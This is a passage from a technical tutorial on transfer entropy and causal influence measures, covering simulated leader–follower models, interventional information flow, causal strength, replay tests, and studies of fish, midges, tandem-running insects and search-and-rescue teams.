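A 2026 revision of *Modes of Information Flow* reports that De Lellis, Marín and Porfiri found more false positives in significance tests based on intrinsic flow than in tests based on transfer entropy. The revision therefore recommends testing for a link with transfer entropy and using intrinsic flow only to measure its strength. It applies this rule to daily rises and falls of the S&P 500 index and 252 of its stocks from 2000 to 2008. Intrinsic flow was significant from the index to 80 stocks, but not from any stock to the index. However, 134 stocks had significant shared flow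 to the index, meaning that their pasts contained predictive information about the index that its own past also contained.

### Modes in simulated collective motion

Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, measured the three modes in simulated particles that steer towards a weighted average of their neighbours' headings. They began with one leader and one follower, where only the leader influenced the other particle. When neither particle's next heading depended on its own present heading, all the flow was intrinsic and ran from leader to follower. Making the follower's next heading also depend on its own present heading added a small synergistic flow.

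Giving the leader a memory produced false information flow from follower to leader, some of it intrinsic. The researchers attribute this to the leader's older history. However, the leader's next heading in this model depends only on its present heading and random noise, so the follower would add no information if the analysis conditioned on the exact present heading. The false flow probably arose because the analysis sorted headings into coarse categories.

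In another version, the leader picked a new heading, independent of the old one, at every other step and kept it in between. The intrinsic flow from follower to leader disappeared, but some transfer entropy remained, all of it synergistic. Comparing the two particles' headings showed whether the leader had just kept its heading or picked a new one, and therefore what it would do next. The follower's heading thus improved predictions of the leader without influencing it. The leader's previous heading would have given the same information, so a longer target history should remove this false link.

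Sattari and colleagues then simulated a leader with 1, 3, 7 or 15 followers, all of which also influenced the leader. A plot of transfer entropy against noise had a small bump at a moderate noise level, which came entirely from synergy. As the group grew, the synergy from leader to follower shrank if the followers influenced one another but hardly changed if they did not. Synergy in a single leader–follower pair can therefore hint at how the rest of the group interacts, without conditioning on the other agents, if comparable groups of different sizes are available. They left its value for classifying leaders and followers to future work.

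### Influence that changes with the state

Averages can also hide when each kind of influence occurs. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*, calculate redundant, unique and synergistic influence for each combination of source and target states. They assign information to redundancy first, then to unique influence, and finally to synergy, so that they don't count any of it twice.

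They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, the target's next value depended on the source when the source was positive and on the target's own past otherwise. The method found unique influence from the source when the source was positive. When the source was negative, it found redundancy and synergy, because an observer needed the source to know which rule applied and the target's past to know the result. In the second system, the switch between rules depended on the target's next value instead. The two systems had similar averages, but the state-by-state results correctly showed opposite patterns. A state-by-state version of conditional transfer entropy detected neither pattern, because it combines unique and synergistic influence in one number.

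This level of detail requires a lot of data. In an application to the Pacific climate, 780 months of records were too few to estimate synergy reliably.

### Reporting a link that rises under conditioning

Suppose the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ rises from 0.05 to 0.13 bits when an analyst conditions on $Z$. The analyst should report both values, the past values in the conditioning set, and the collective transfer entropy from $Y$ and $Z$. The analyst could write that $Y$'s past improves the prediction of $X$ by 0.05 bits for someone who knows $X$'s past, and by 0.13 bits for someone who also knows $Z$'s. The difference of 0.08 bits is the net synergy, which is synergy minus redundancy. If neither can be negative, the synergy is at least 0.08 bits.

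The rise may be an artifact of the larger conditioning set, so the analyst should compare bias-corrected values. Repeating the calculation on resampled blocks of the record gives a range for the difference.

Even a real rise may not reflect joint influence. In the earlier alarm example, conditioning on the alarm $M$ created a false link from $P$ to $Q$. Conditioning on $P$ also raises the $M$-to-$Q$ value from 0.311 to 0.5 bits, although $M$ doesn't influence $Q$ either. Both links also rise in the paired coins example, so we can't tell a collider from a joint influence from the rise alone. The report should say what else is known about how $Z$ could affect $X$.

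If joint influence is plausible, the analyst can check how $X$ responds to $Y$ at different values of $Z$. In the additive example, a higher source value always raises the target by the same amount, so two ordinary arrows with conditional values describe the influence well. With the paired coins, the effect of one coin reverses when the other changes, so a single joint arrow labelled with the collective value of 1 bit is more accurate. If the analyst reports a separate figure for unique or synergistic information, they should name the definition used to calculate it.

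## When a link can be read as causal influence

Transfer entropy shows whether the source's past helps to predict the target. Anyone who plans to act on the result also needs to know whether changing the source would change the target. There can be influence without transfer entropy. For example, when a follower copies a leader who never switches, the transfer entropy is zero, but forcing the leader to switch would change the follower at once. A hidden driver can also produce transfer entropy where there is no influence.

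*One Thing Leads to Another* distinguishes predictive causality, where one series helps predict another, from structural causality, where intervening on the cause would change the effect. The intervention only has to be possible in principle, so the Moon counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move it.

### Interventional information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed a measure of causal effect in bits. They compare it to tracking a river's water by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looking for it downstream. Here the dye is a source state chosen by an outside hand. Anything the target then shares with the source must have come from it. For a source $Y$ and a target $X$, the interventional information flow is

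$$I(Y \to X) = \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{x} p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y)) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y))}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y'))}$$

where $\mathrm{do}(y)$ means that somebody sets the source to $y$, whatever it would have done by itself, and $p(y)$ is how often the source is normally in that state. Without the interventions, the formula is ordinary mutual information.

This version counts influence by every route. To measure only direct influence, the outside hand also sets the target's other causes, $Z$:

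$$I(Y \to X \mid \mathrm{do}(Z)) = \sum_{z} p(z) \sum_{y} p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(z)) \sum_{x} p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y,z)) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y,z))}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid \mathrm{do}(z))\, p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y',z))}$$

An example from Ay and Polani shows why records alone may not be enough to calculate information flow. Suppose two supervisors always give a worker the same order, decided by a coin flip. In the first workplace, the worker obeys the first supervisor and ignores the second. In the second workplace, the worker obeys when the supervisors agree and would act at random if they disagreed. Because the supervisors always agree, both workplaces produce the same records. But with the second supervisor's order held fixed, the flow from the first supervisor to the worker is 1 bit in the first workplace and 0.311 bits in the second.

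### Recovering the flow from observation

Sometimes an analyst can work out the effect of an intervention without making one. The back-door adjustment, which comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, does this with a set of recorded variables $U$:

$$p(x \mid \mathrm{do}(y)) = \sum_u p(x \mid y, u)\, p(u)$$

Ordinary conditioning weights each $u$ by how often it accompanies $y$. The adjustment weights it by how often it occurs overall, because setting the source by hand breaks the connection between $u$ and $y$.

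Suppose a driver $D$ is a fair coin and agent $A$ copies it correctly nine times in ten. Agent $B$ then copies either $D$ or $A$, with equal probability. When $A$ shows 1, $B$ shows 1 95% of the time, so $A$ and $B$ share 0.714 bits of mutual information. Much of that comes from $D$. If $A$ shows 1, $B$ always shows 1 when $D$ is 1, and does so half the time when $D$ is 0. Weighting the two values of $D$ equally gives 75%, so the information flow from $A$ to $B$ is only $1 - h(0.25) = 0.189$ bits.

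The adjustment works if $U$ contains nothing that the source affects and blocks every path between source and target that includes an arrow into the source. The record must also contain every relevant combination of states. The supervisors never disagree, so no adjustment can show what the worker would do if they did.

### Causal effect without transfer in rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the two kinds of measure on rule 54, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The interventional information flow from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits, well above the 0.080 bits of apparent and 0.193 bits of complete transfer entropy given earlier, which used a target history of 16 steps.

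Much of the difference comes from the background of the grid, where cells repeat sequences of up to four steps. A cell's last 16 states predict its next one almost perfectly there, so its neighbour adds almost no information and the transfer entropy is close to zero. But a cell could not sustain such a long sequence alone. It relies on its neighbours to hold some of the information and return it a few steps later. Changing a neighbour's state would therefore change what the cell does next, and the information flow is about as high in the background as in the small patterns that travel across it. The same can happen in a team with a steady routine, where each person's next move is predictable from their own past even though everyone would be disrupted if one person stopped.

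With a target history of 1, the complete transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore recommend that anyone using complete transfer entropy to approximate causal effect include only the past states of the target that directly affect its next state. For the leader and follower from the first section, this gives the right answer in both directions. The follower's past has no effect on its next choice, so leaving it out gives 1 bit from leader to follower, which equals the information flow. The leader's last choice does affect its next one, so keeping it gives zero from follower to leader. Leaving out a past state that affects the target would still create a false link, so the short history is safe only if the analyst knows how the target works.

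The researchers also measured transfer from two cells away, which is too far for any influence to travel in one step. Apparent transfer entropy was still positive because the distant cell was correlated with a real cause. Complete transfer entropy and information flow were both zero.

### What a causal reading assumes

*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) treats transfer entropy as a test of conditional independence. Concluding from the result that a direct cause is present or absent requires five further assumptions.

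**No hidden common driver.** The record must include every process that influences both agents. Agents that anticipate one another can violate this assumption and even reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose a kicker takes a long series of penalties, choosing a side at random each time. The goalkeeper reads the run-up and dives just before the kick, to the correct side 80% of the time. If the log contains only dives and kicks, the transfer entropy is $1 - h(0.2) = 0.278$ bits from goalkeeper to kicker and zero in the other direction. But forcing the goalkeeper to dive the other way at the last moment would not change the kick, because the kicker's unrecorded intention drives both. Recording the run-up and conditioning on it would remove the false link, provided the goalkeeper reacts to nothing else.

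Under the **causal Markov condition**, once an analyst knows a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects gives more information about it. Runge notes that this holds automatically if the noise in each variable is independent. Two programs that generate random actions from the same seed violate the condition. If one runs a step behind the other, it repeats the other's random actions exactly, and transfer entropy can reach 1 bit even though the programs have never interacted.

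**Faithfulness** requires every direct influence to leave a statistical trace, but perfectly synchronised agents may leave none. If two agents start with the same choice and copy each other without error, neither ever changes, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though forcing one to switch would change the other. Influences can also cancel. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, give the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of raising the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. Similarly, a message might encourage a worker to speed up and prompt a supervisor to slow the same worker down.

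**Stationarity** here means that the rules by which agents respond must stay the same. A random walk meets this requirement even as it wanders from its start, because each step follows the same rule. A learner violates it by copying its partner for half the record and doing the opposite for the other half. If the partner acts at random, the transfer entropy from partner to learner, with history lengths of 1, is 1 bit in each half but zero over the whole record. Drift can also create false links. Sun and colleagues recommend dividing such a record into stationary segments.

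**Adequate sampling.** The time between recordings must be shorter than the time one agent takes to influence another. *CausalTime* (2023) calls this a strong assumption because many real records are sampled too slowly. If trading programs react within milliseconds but the log has one entry per second, an action and the response to it appear in the same entry, and transfer entropy may miss the link.

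Even when these assumptions hold for the system, the record may lack the situations that would reveal an influence. Lizier and Prokopenko mention a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. Transfer entropy cannot identify the short circuit as a cause unless the record includes a case where it occurs near something flammable and no other possible trigger is present.

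An analyst can look for changing behaviour in the data and can often record faster. Hidden drivers are harder to deal with.

### Allowing for hidden drivers

When agent $A$'s past predicts agent $B$'s next move, the search methods tsFCI and LPCMCI initially allow two explanations, that $A$ influences $B$ or that a hidden process drives both. Time order excludes influence from $B$'s later move to $A$'s earlier one.

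Recording a third agent can sometimes show whether $A$ influences $B$ or a hidden process drives both. Suppose $W$ influences $A$ and can affect $B$ only through $A$. If $A$ influences $B$ and there is no hidden process, $W$'s past predicts $B$, but stops doing so once the analyst conditions on $A$. If a hidden process drives both and $A$ has no effect on $B$, $W$ gives no information about $B$ until the analyst conditions on $A$, which is a collider like the alarm in the earlier example.

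We can therefore use these methods to infer whether one agent influences another, even when the record is incomplete. They still need faithfulness and enough data for a finding of independence to be reliable. If $A$ influences $B$ and a hidden process also drives both, $W$ predicts $B$ with or without conditioning on $A$, and the methods may not determine whether $A$ influences $B$.

Convergent cross mapping takes another approach, designed for deterministic systems. If a leader drives a follower, the follower's history contains traces of the leader, so the analyst tries to reconstruct the leader from the follower. *One Thing Leads to Another* illustrates this with two equations, written here for a leader $L$ and a follower $F$:

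$$L_{n+1} = 3.9\,L_n(1-L_n), \qquad F_{n+1} = 3.7\,F_n(1-F_n-0.2\,L_n)$$

Rearranging the second equation gives the leader's value from two successive values of the follower. The reverse is impossible, because the leader's equation doesn't contain the follower. Successfully reconstructing the leader from the follower is therefore evidence that the leader drives the follower, although a prediction test might suggest that the follower drives the leader.

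The tutorial concludes that Granger causality would report a false influence from follower to leader here. That would happen only if the record were imprecise or the model fit poorly, because the leader's exact last value already determines its next one. With exact values and a target history of 2, transfer entropy instead misses the true link, giving it a value of zero, because the follower's past already reveals everything about the leader.

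Cross mapping works less well for agents that act partly at random, because their histories don't determine the state of whatever drives them. It also can't establish direction when two agents are so closely synchronised that the state of either can be estimated from the other's history.

### Why the size of transfer entropy is not causal strength

Even when a link is causal, a larger transfer entropy does not mean a stronger influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, show this with two agents that copy each other's last choice, each with the same chance of error, $\varepsilon$. With a target history of at least 2, the transfer entropy in each direction is $h(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)) - h(\varepsilon)$. Their own measure, causal strength, is $1 - h(\varepsilon)$:

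| Chance of a copying error | Transfer entropy, bits | Causal strength, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.919 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.989 |

As two agents copy each other more accurately, causal strength rises towards 1 bit, while transfer entropy rises and then falls almost to zero. Transfer entropy falls because the target is increasingly copying back its own choice from two steps ago, which the source had copied, so the source adds less to what the target's past already shows.

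Causal strength measures what would happen if somebody cut the arrow from source to target. The target would no longer receive the source's real state but a random one, drawn with the same overall frequencies. If $z$ stands for the target's other direct causes, causal strength is

$$C_{Y \to X} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y,z)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y',z)\,p(y')}$$

In one example, older people ask for a vaccine more often but benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of vaccines to people chosen at random, whether or not they asked. Causal strength measures how much the resulting infections would differ from those that occur when people choose for themselves.

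Janzing and colleagues derived the measure from several requirements. For example, it should equal mutual information when the source is the target's only cause, and it should not depend on what influences the source. They proved that causal strength is at least as large as the conditional mutual information between source and target given the target's other direct causes, and equals it when the source is independent of those causes. A conditional transfer entropy that conditions on exactly those causes is therefore a lower bound on causal strength.

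Interventional information flow does not meet their requirements either. Suppose $A$ copies a fair coin $D$ perfectly, and $B$ is 1 if $A$ and $D$ differ and 0 otherwise, so $B$ is always 0. With $D$ held fixed, the information flow from $A$ to $B$ is zero, because setting $D$ also determines $A$. But if $B$ received a random value in place of $A$'s, it would be 1 half the time, so the causal strength is 1 bit. Calculating the causal strength requires knowing how $B$ responds when $A$ and $D$ differ, which never happens in the record.

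Causal strength also does not divide credit among several sources. If three advisers always repeat a leader's choice and the target follows the majority, cutting off one adviser does not change the target's choice. The arrow from each adviser to the target therefore has a strength of zero, although the three arrows together have a strength of 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing and colleagues never intended their measure to attribute contributions.

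All these measures also depend on how often the source varies. Schamberg and colleagues use a lottery as an example. Winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but so few people win that the lottery gives almost no information about spending in general. If one person in a million wins, the information cannot exceed about 0.00002 bits. A rarely sent emergency signal that everyone obeys will have a low value for the same reason. For measuring what a signal does when sent, the change in the target's behaviour is more useful than the number of bits.

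### Replaying a run with one action changed

Simulated and software agents allow a direct test of influence. The procedure is:

1. Save the complete state of the run at some moment, including the environment, every agent's memory and the random number generators.
2. Restore that state and run the system forward without changes, to check that it reproduces the original.
3. Restore it again, replace one action by the source, and run it forward for the same number of steps.
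4. Compare what the target does in the two runs.

Any difference between the runs must come from the changed action, because everything else, including hidden drivers, was the same when they split. The analyst therefore doesn't need to identify those drivers. Each agent should have its own random number generator. Otherwise, a changed action might make one agent draw an extra random number and change the numbers all the others draw.

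The test measures total influence if the other agents respond freely, but only direct influence if they are forced to repeat their recorded actions. Repeating the test at many moments, with replacement actions drawn at their usual frequencies, gives the probabilities needed to calculate the information flow. Trying rare actions more often shows the influence the source could have rather than the influence it normally has.

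Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar comparison to train agents. They rewarded an agent for actions that changed what others were likely to do. The reward for agent $k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \log_2 \frac{p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)}{\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)}$$

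where $a_k$ is the action it took, $\tilde a_k$ ranges over the actions it could have taken, and $s_j$ is what agent $j$ sees and remembers. Suppose agent $k$ moves on 20% of such occasions and otherwise stays still. Agent $j$ goes north with a probability of 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if it stays. Averaged over $k$'s options, the probability is 0.26. Moving then earns 1.32 bits and staying earns 0.12. The average reward, 0.36 bits, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation.

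Mutual information usually doesn't establish causation, but here the researchers can give agent $j$'s program a different input and read off its new probabilities. They also record every input, including the agent's internal memory, so no unobserved variable can drive both agents' behaviour. This causal interpretation applies fully only to the basic version, in which influencers act first and the calculation has access to the other agents' programs. In a later version, each agent learns to predict the others from their observed behaviour, so the accuracy of its influence scores depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

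In one game, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed its plans. Rewarding influence generally improved cooperation, but Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent could also influence others in uncooperative ways.

Their measure covers only the other agent's next action. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the effect on that agent's next state. They stress that influence depends on the situation. For example, a robot can strongly affect another when it is close to the other's path, but not when it is far away. Replays from only a few moments could therefore miss influence that occurs at other times in a run.

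*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison over several steps so that it can detect delayed effects, such as when an agent gives way to a teammate who later catches the prey. It compares an agent's real action with 64 alternatives. Every branch starts from the same state, with the other agents taking the same first actions, and then all agents respond freely. The score is the average distance between teammates' future states in the real branch and in the alternatives. MAGIC rewards high scores mainly when the team is also doing better than expected. On six StarCraft tasks, its agents won 86.0% of games on average, compared with 78.1% for the method of Du and colleagues.

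MAGIC uses a neural network to predict how each branch would continue, rather than replaying the actual game, and the network's errors accumulate. Yu and colleagues tested how well the predictions separated actions with large effects from those with small effects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The predictions scored 0.94 for one step ahead, 0.90 for three, 0.58 for eight and 0.49 for ten. Three steps gave the best win rate, because one step missed delayed effects and ten steps gave no usable information about influence.

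An exact replay avoids these prediction errors, but the number of steps still matters because even a trivial change in a complex game may eventually alter everything that follows. An analyst should therefore report how soon the target's behaviour changed and by how much, and compare this with the effects of equally small changes by other agents.

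## Studies of animal groups and human teams

Researchers have used transfer entropy to look for leaders in schools of fish, swarms of insects and teams of people. Leading is easy to confuse with merely acting first, because transfer entropy can be positive in either case. An agent leads another if changing its behavior would change the other's, and merely acts first if the other would have done the same thing a little later anyway.

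Daftari, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, illustrate the problem with a race. The runners behind seem to follow the one in front, but each is heading for the finish independently. If they run at a steady pace, conditioning on the target's past solves the problem, because a runner's own past already predicts where they will be next. But if the course has hills, the runner in front slows at the foot of each one, and the runner behind slows at the same place a few seconds later. The first runner's speed then helps predict the second's, so transfer entropy is positive although neither influences the other.

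Daftari and colleagues studied two golden shiners (small schooling fish) in a ring-shaped tank. In their model, a follower goes wherever the leader was $T$ seconds ago, with some error. The time-delayed mutual information between the two positions peaks at a delay of $T$, but stays roughly flat for two fish that ignore each other. They preferred this measure to transfer entropy because it needs less data. The peak was at about 0.53 seconds in a 30-minute recording of one pair, which they picked because one fish nearly always seemed to be following the other.

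The researchers accept that this peak is consistent with following but doesn't prove it. The peak is evidence that the similarity between the two fish's paths isn't a coincidence. But a peak would also appear if both fish reacted to the same cue and one reacted sooner, and it would fall at the difference between their reaction times.

Four studies of real groups show how analysts have dealt with this. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, filmed fish reversing direction. Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior*, tracked swarming midges. Ants and termites that travel in pairs are the subject of Valentini, Mizumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors*. Finally, Hashimoto, Aung and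 colleagues (2026), in *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, used GPS tracks from search-and-rescue teams. Their main choices were:

| Study | Variable | Target history | Source lag | Other agents conditioned on | Comparison for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosato and colleagues | Change in heading (target), relative heading (source) | 3 steps of 0.02 s | 0.12 s | None | Resampled surrogates |
| Lord and colleagues | Acceleration in three dimensions | 1 value | 0.05 s | Chosen by greedy search | About 1,000 permutations |
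| Valentini and colleagues, ants | Turning or pausing | 9 steps of 1.5 s (turning), 13 steps of 0.97 s (pausing) | One step | None | 50 sets of mismatched pairs |
| Valentini and colleagues, termites | Turning or pausing | 1 or 2 steps of 0.17 to 0.50 s | One step | None | 50 sets of mismatched pairs |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Speed | 1 step of 1 s | Set by cross-correlation | None | 1,000 shuffles of 60-second blocks |

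### Fish making a U-turn

Crosato and colleagues put groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where a fish can only swim on or turn back. Over ten one-hour trials, the groups made 455 U-turns. The target variable was the change in a fish's heading. The source variable was the difference between its heading and another fish's, because models of schooling usually assume that fish turn to align with their neighbours. The researchers chose the history lengths that best predicted the next value, then tried every lag from 0.02 to 1 second. Average transfer entropy peaked at 0.12 seconds, a plausible reaction time for a fish.

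Local transfer entropy was low while the fish swam steadily and rose sharply during U-turns. Local transfer entropy to a turning fish was positive from fish that had already turned and negative from fish that had not. In one U-turn, for example, the second fish to turn had one positive peak, from the first fish, and three negative peaks, from the fish still swimming in the original direction.

A negative value means only that the source's heading was a misleading predictor of the other fish's turn, not that the source was holding that fish back. The first fish to turn had negative incoming values on average, so the others' headings did not help to predict its turn, as we would expect of a fish that started the turn by itself.

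Nothing in the tank or the procedure prompted the turns, which makes it less likely that the fish were responding to a shared cue. Positive transfer entropy was strongest from a fish to those behind it, as in earlier work on birds, bats and fish. But this is not independent evidence of leadership, because the fish that turns first ends up in front.

The analysis has two weaknesses. First, it treats each pair separately, so the last fish to turn can show positive transfer entropy from all four others even if it watched only one. Second, the source variable is partly made from the target's own heading, while the target's history contains only changes in heading, so some of the information may come from the target. Replacing the source's heading with one from another trial, while keeping the target's, would show how much of it does. Crosato and colleagues describe their results as predictive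 rather than causal, which seems right.

Kent, Lukeman and colleagues (2019), in *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*, applied a similar analysis to five kinds of rainbowfish and found higher transfer entropy in fast, well-aligned groups than in slow, poorly aligned ones. They assumed a lag of 0.1 seconds but had first smoothed the fish's positions over 0.2 seconds, which may have affected the transfer entropy values.

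### Midges and their distant neighbours

Male midges swarm to find mates, and their flight looks so disorderly that nobody can tell by eye which midges are interacting. Lord and colleagues filmed 126 swarms at 100 frames per second and analysed one-second windows, because they expected the links to keep changing. They based the lag on the midges' flight path, which is usually straight for up to 0.1 seconds before a sudden acceleration. They chose the conditioning set with the greedy search of Sun, Taylor and Bollt, and always kept the target's own past in it. Of the four studies, only theirs conditions on other agents, so it is the best protected against mistaking indirect links for direct ones.

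On average, two or three other midges influenced each midge, whatever the size of the swarm. The closest of these influencers was often not the midge's nearest neighbour. Even a rule under which midges follow their nearest neighbour four times in five, and a random midge otherwise, did not fit the distances well. This challenges the many models in which animals respond only to those nearby.

The number of influences is less convincing than the distances. Each window has only 100 samples, and with two other midges in the conditioning set, the estimate already involves 15 dimensions (three each for the target's next acceleration, its past, the candidate source and the two others). Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to shrink towards zero in high dimensions, so the search might stop after two or three midges even if more influenced the target.

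Pilkiewicz, Lemasson and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools*, ran the same search on simulated flocks of 50 agents. When agents aligned only with those nearby, the search found a median of eight influential neighbours. When every agent aligned with all the others, it found only four, because the headings were so similar that a few of them gave nearly all the available information. This is another reason for doubt, because the search counts how many neighbours an observer needs to predict an agent, which can be far fewer than the number the agent responds to.

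Lord and colleagues also showed that most links persisted when they moved the window slightly, but overlapping windows share most of their data, so a false link would persist too. Permuting the accelerations also destroys any autocorrelation, which can make a test too lenient. There is no independent evidence of which midges respond to which. A useful check would be to run the search on midges from different swarms, where it should find no links.

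### Simulated swarms with known leaders

In a simulation, the analyst can compare the results with the known truth. *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (Sun, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) simulated a swarm in which 15% of members were covert leaders. The leaders preferred to move to the right, but the others treated them like any other member. The study measured transfer entropy between pairs of members, conditioning on speed as well as on the target's past.

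While the swarm was organising itself, leaders received less information than followers did, and this difference was clearer than any difference in how much they sent. A leader's turns depend partly on its own preferred direction, so its neighbours' movements are less useful for predicting them. The first fish to turn in the tank had a similar pattern.

However, the researchers estimated the probabilities separately for leaders and followers, so they had to know already which individuals were leaders. Their result shows that the two groups differ, but not that an analyst could use the difference to find unknown leaders. Conditioning on speed also doesn't remove indirect links through other members of the swarm.

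In *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020) tested whether transfer entropy could identify leaders when the roles were not known in advance. Each simulated particle steered towards the average heading of the particles within a certain distance, with leaders weighted 1.05 and followers 1.00. The researchers scored each particle by its average outgoing transfer entropy minus its average incoming transfer entropy, and classified those with high scores as leaders. Accuracy improved with longer tracks and larger interaction distances.

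Basak and colleagues also point out that including moments when two agents are too far apart to interact lowers the measured transfer entropy. Suppose a source flips a fair coin at each step, and a target copies the result when it is within range and chooses at random otherwise. The transfer entropy is 1 bit if the analysis includes only the moments within range, but 0.189 bits if it includes all moments and the target is out of range half the time. One agent can therefore strongly influence another at close range even when the transfer entropy over the whole record is low.

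### Tandem-running ants and termites

Some ants and termites travel in pairs, with one following closely behind the other. The leader releases a scent that attracts the follower, and the follower taps the leader's body with its antennae. These runs look much the same in both kinds of insect, but an ant leads a nestmate along a route so that the nestmate can later travel it alone, while a termite pair usually only needs to stay together until it finds a home.

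Valentini and colleagues coded 15 minutes of each run in two ways. One recorded whether each insect was turning clockwise or anticlockwise, and the other whether it was moving or pausing, with the shortest 10% of steps counted as pauses. For surrogates, they paired leaders with followers from different runs. The table gives transfer entropy in bits, with the surrogate average in brackets:

| Species | Behaviour | Leader to follower | Follower to leader |
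|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, *T. rugatulus* | Turning | 0.149 (0.037) | 0.037 (0.037) |
| Ant, *T. rugatulus* | Pausing | 0.006 (0.005) | 0.042 (0.008) |
| Termite, *C. formosanus* | Turning | 0.206 (0.001) | 0.009 (0.001) |
| Termite, *C. formosanus* | Pausing | 0.030 (<0.001) | 0.006 (<0.001) |
| Termite, *R. speratus* | Turning | 0.180 (<0.001) | 0.003 (<0.001) |
| Termite, *R. speratus* | Pausing | 0.023 (<0.001) | 0.006 (<0.001) |

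In all three species, the leader's turns predicted the follower's. In termites, the leader's pauses also predicted the follower's, but in ants the follower's pauses predicted the leader's. The researchers compare the ant follower's signals to a listener saying "mm-hmm", and suggest that they let the follower control how fast it has to take in the route.

The researchers detected the ant follower's influence on the leader only when they coded turning and pausing separately. When they combined the two behaviours in a single variable with three states, the transfer entropy from follower to leader was 0.184 bits, almost the same as the 0.185 bits in the surrogates.

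Comparison with surrogates also helps keep bias from being mistaken for weak influence. The transfer entropy from ant follower to leader for turning was 0.037 bits, but with nine past values and about 12,000 samples, the bias formula from earlier predicts 0.031 bits even between unrelated ants. The surrogate values for termites are much lower because the termite analyses used shorter histories and more samples.

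The researchers tried 900 combinations of time step and history length and kept the one with the largest difference between the two directions. This exaggerates the difference, although they found that the results were robust to other settings. The bends in the ants' corridor could also act like the hills in the runners' race. But the corridor had only five barriers, so its bends can explain few of the 599 steps in each run. Termite leaders also predicted their followers' turns in an open dish, which had no such bends.

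The best independent evidence comes from experiments that removed the follower. In both ants and termites, the leader then stopped and waited. This confirms that ant followers influence their leaders' pauses. It also shows that termite followers can influence their leaders, even though the transfer entropy is only about 0.006 bits. The transfer entropy can be this low because a termite follower rarely loses contact during a run, so its presence hardly varies and gives little information about what the leader will do next.

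### Search-and-rescue teams

Hashimoto and colleagues analysed 18 GPS tracks from six teams in Virginia whose members searched an area along parallel paths. The researchers used the tracks to assign votes to team members, and called the member with the most votes the team's "elected" leader. They compared the distance that each pair of teammates had covered over time. If cross-correlation showed one of them more than a second ahead, that person got a vote. For smaller differences, the vote went to whoever was ahead at least 51% of the time.

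The researchers then calculated transfer entropy from the leader's speed to each follower's speed. It was positive in four teams and negligible in the other two. They conclude that information flowed from leaders to followers, but the analysis only weakly supports this. It tested only one direction, so the followers might have influenced the leader just as much. And because the researchers used the same tracks to identify the leader and to calculate transfer entropy, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. A record of who was in charge would be a better check.

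Using cross-correlation to set the lag is also risky. It finds the delay at which two series are most similar, which can be longer than the true delay when agents change slowly. In the earlier example of a slow target that copies its source one time in five, the true delay is one step, but the correlations at lags of 1 to 4 are 0.56, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59. Cross-correlation selects a lag of 3, where the transfer entropy is less than a quarter of its value at the true lag. A poor choice of lag might therefore explain the two negligible results. In one of those teams, though, the teammates' speeds were also the least correlated, so its members may have moved more independently.

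The positive results could come from the terrain. Hashimoto and colleagues found that searchers' speed falls by about half on a 20% slope, uphill or downhill. The median speed in sweep searches was 0.39 metres per second, so someone walking 0.8 metres ahead of the line reaches a slope about two seconds before the others. The median lag between teammates was also two seconds. Like the runners, the searchers could slow down one after another without responding to one another. The tracks include elevation, so conditioning on slope would help to test this.

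### Partners that researchers control

A researcher can control one agent to test whether it leads the other or merely acts first. If a computer chooses the source's actions without information about the target, the target cannot influence the source. If the computer also chooses at random, a shared cue cannot explain why the source's actions predict the target's.

Nakayama, Ruiz Marín and colleagues (2017) used a similar design in *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams*. They asked 40 people to label photographs of a polluted canal with a partner. Each participant steered a boat along an on-screen map to one of 20 locations, where they either tagged a new photograph or checked the partner's tags. The partner was a program, although the participants thought it was a person. One version was designed to favor tagging and the other checking. Both took account of which locations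 the participant had already visited, but neither responded to the participant's movements as they happened.

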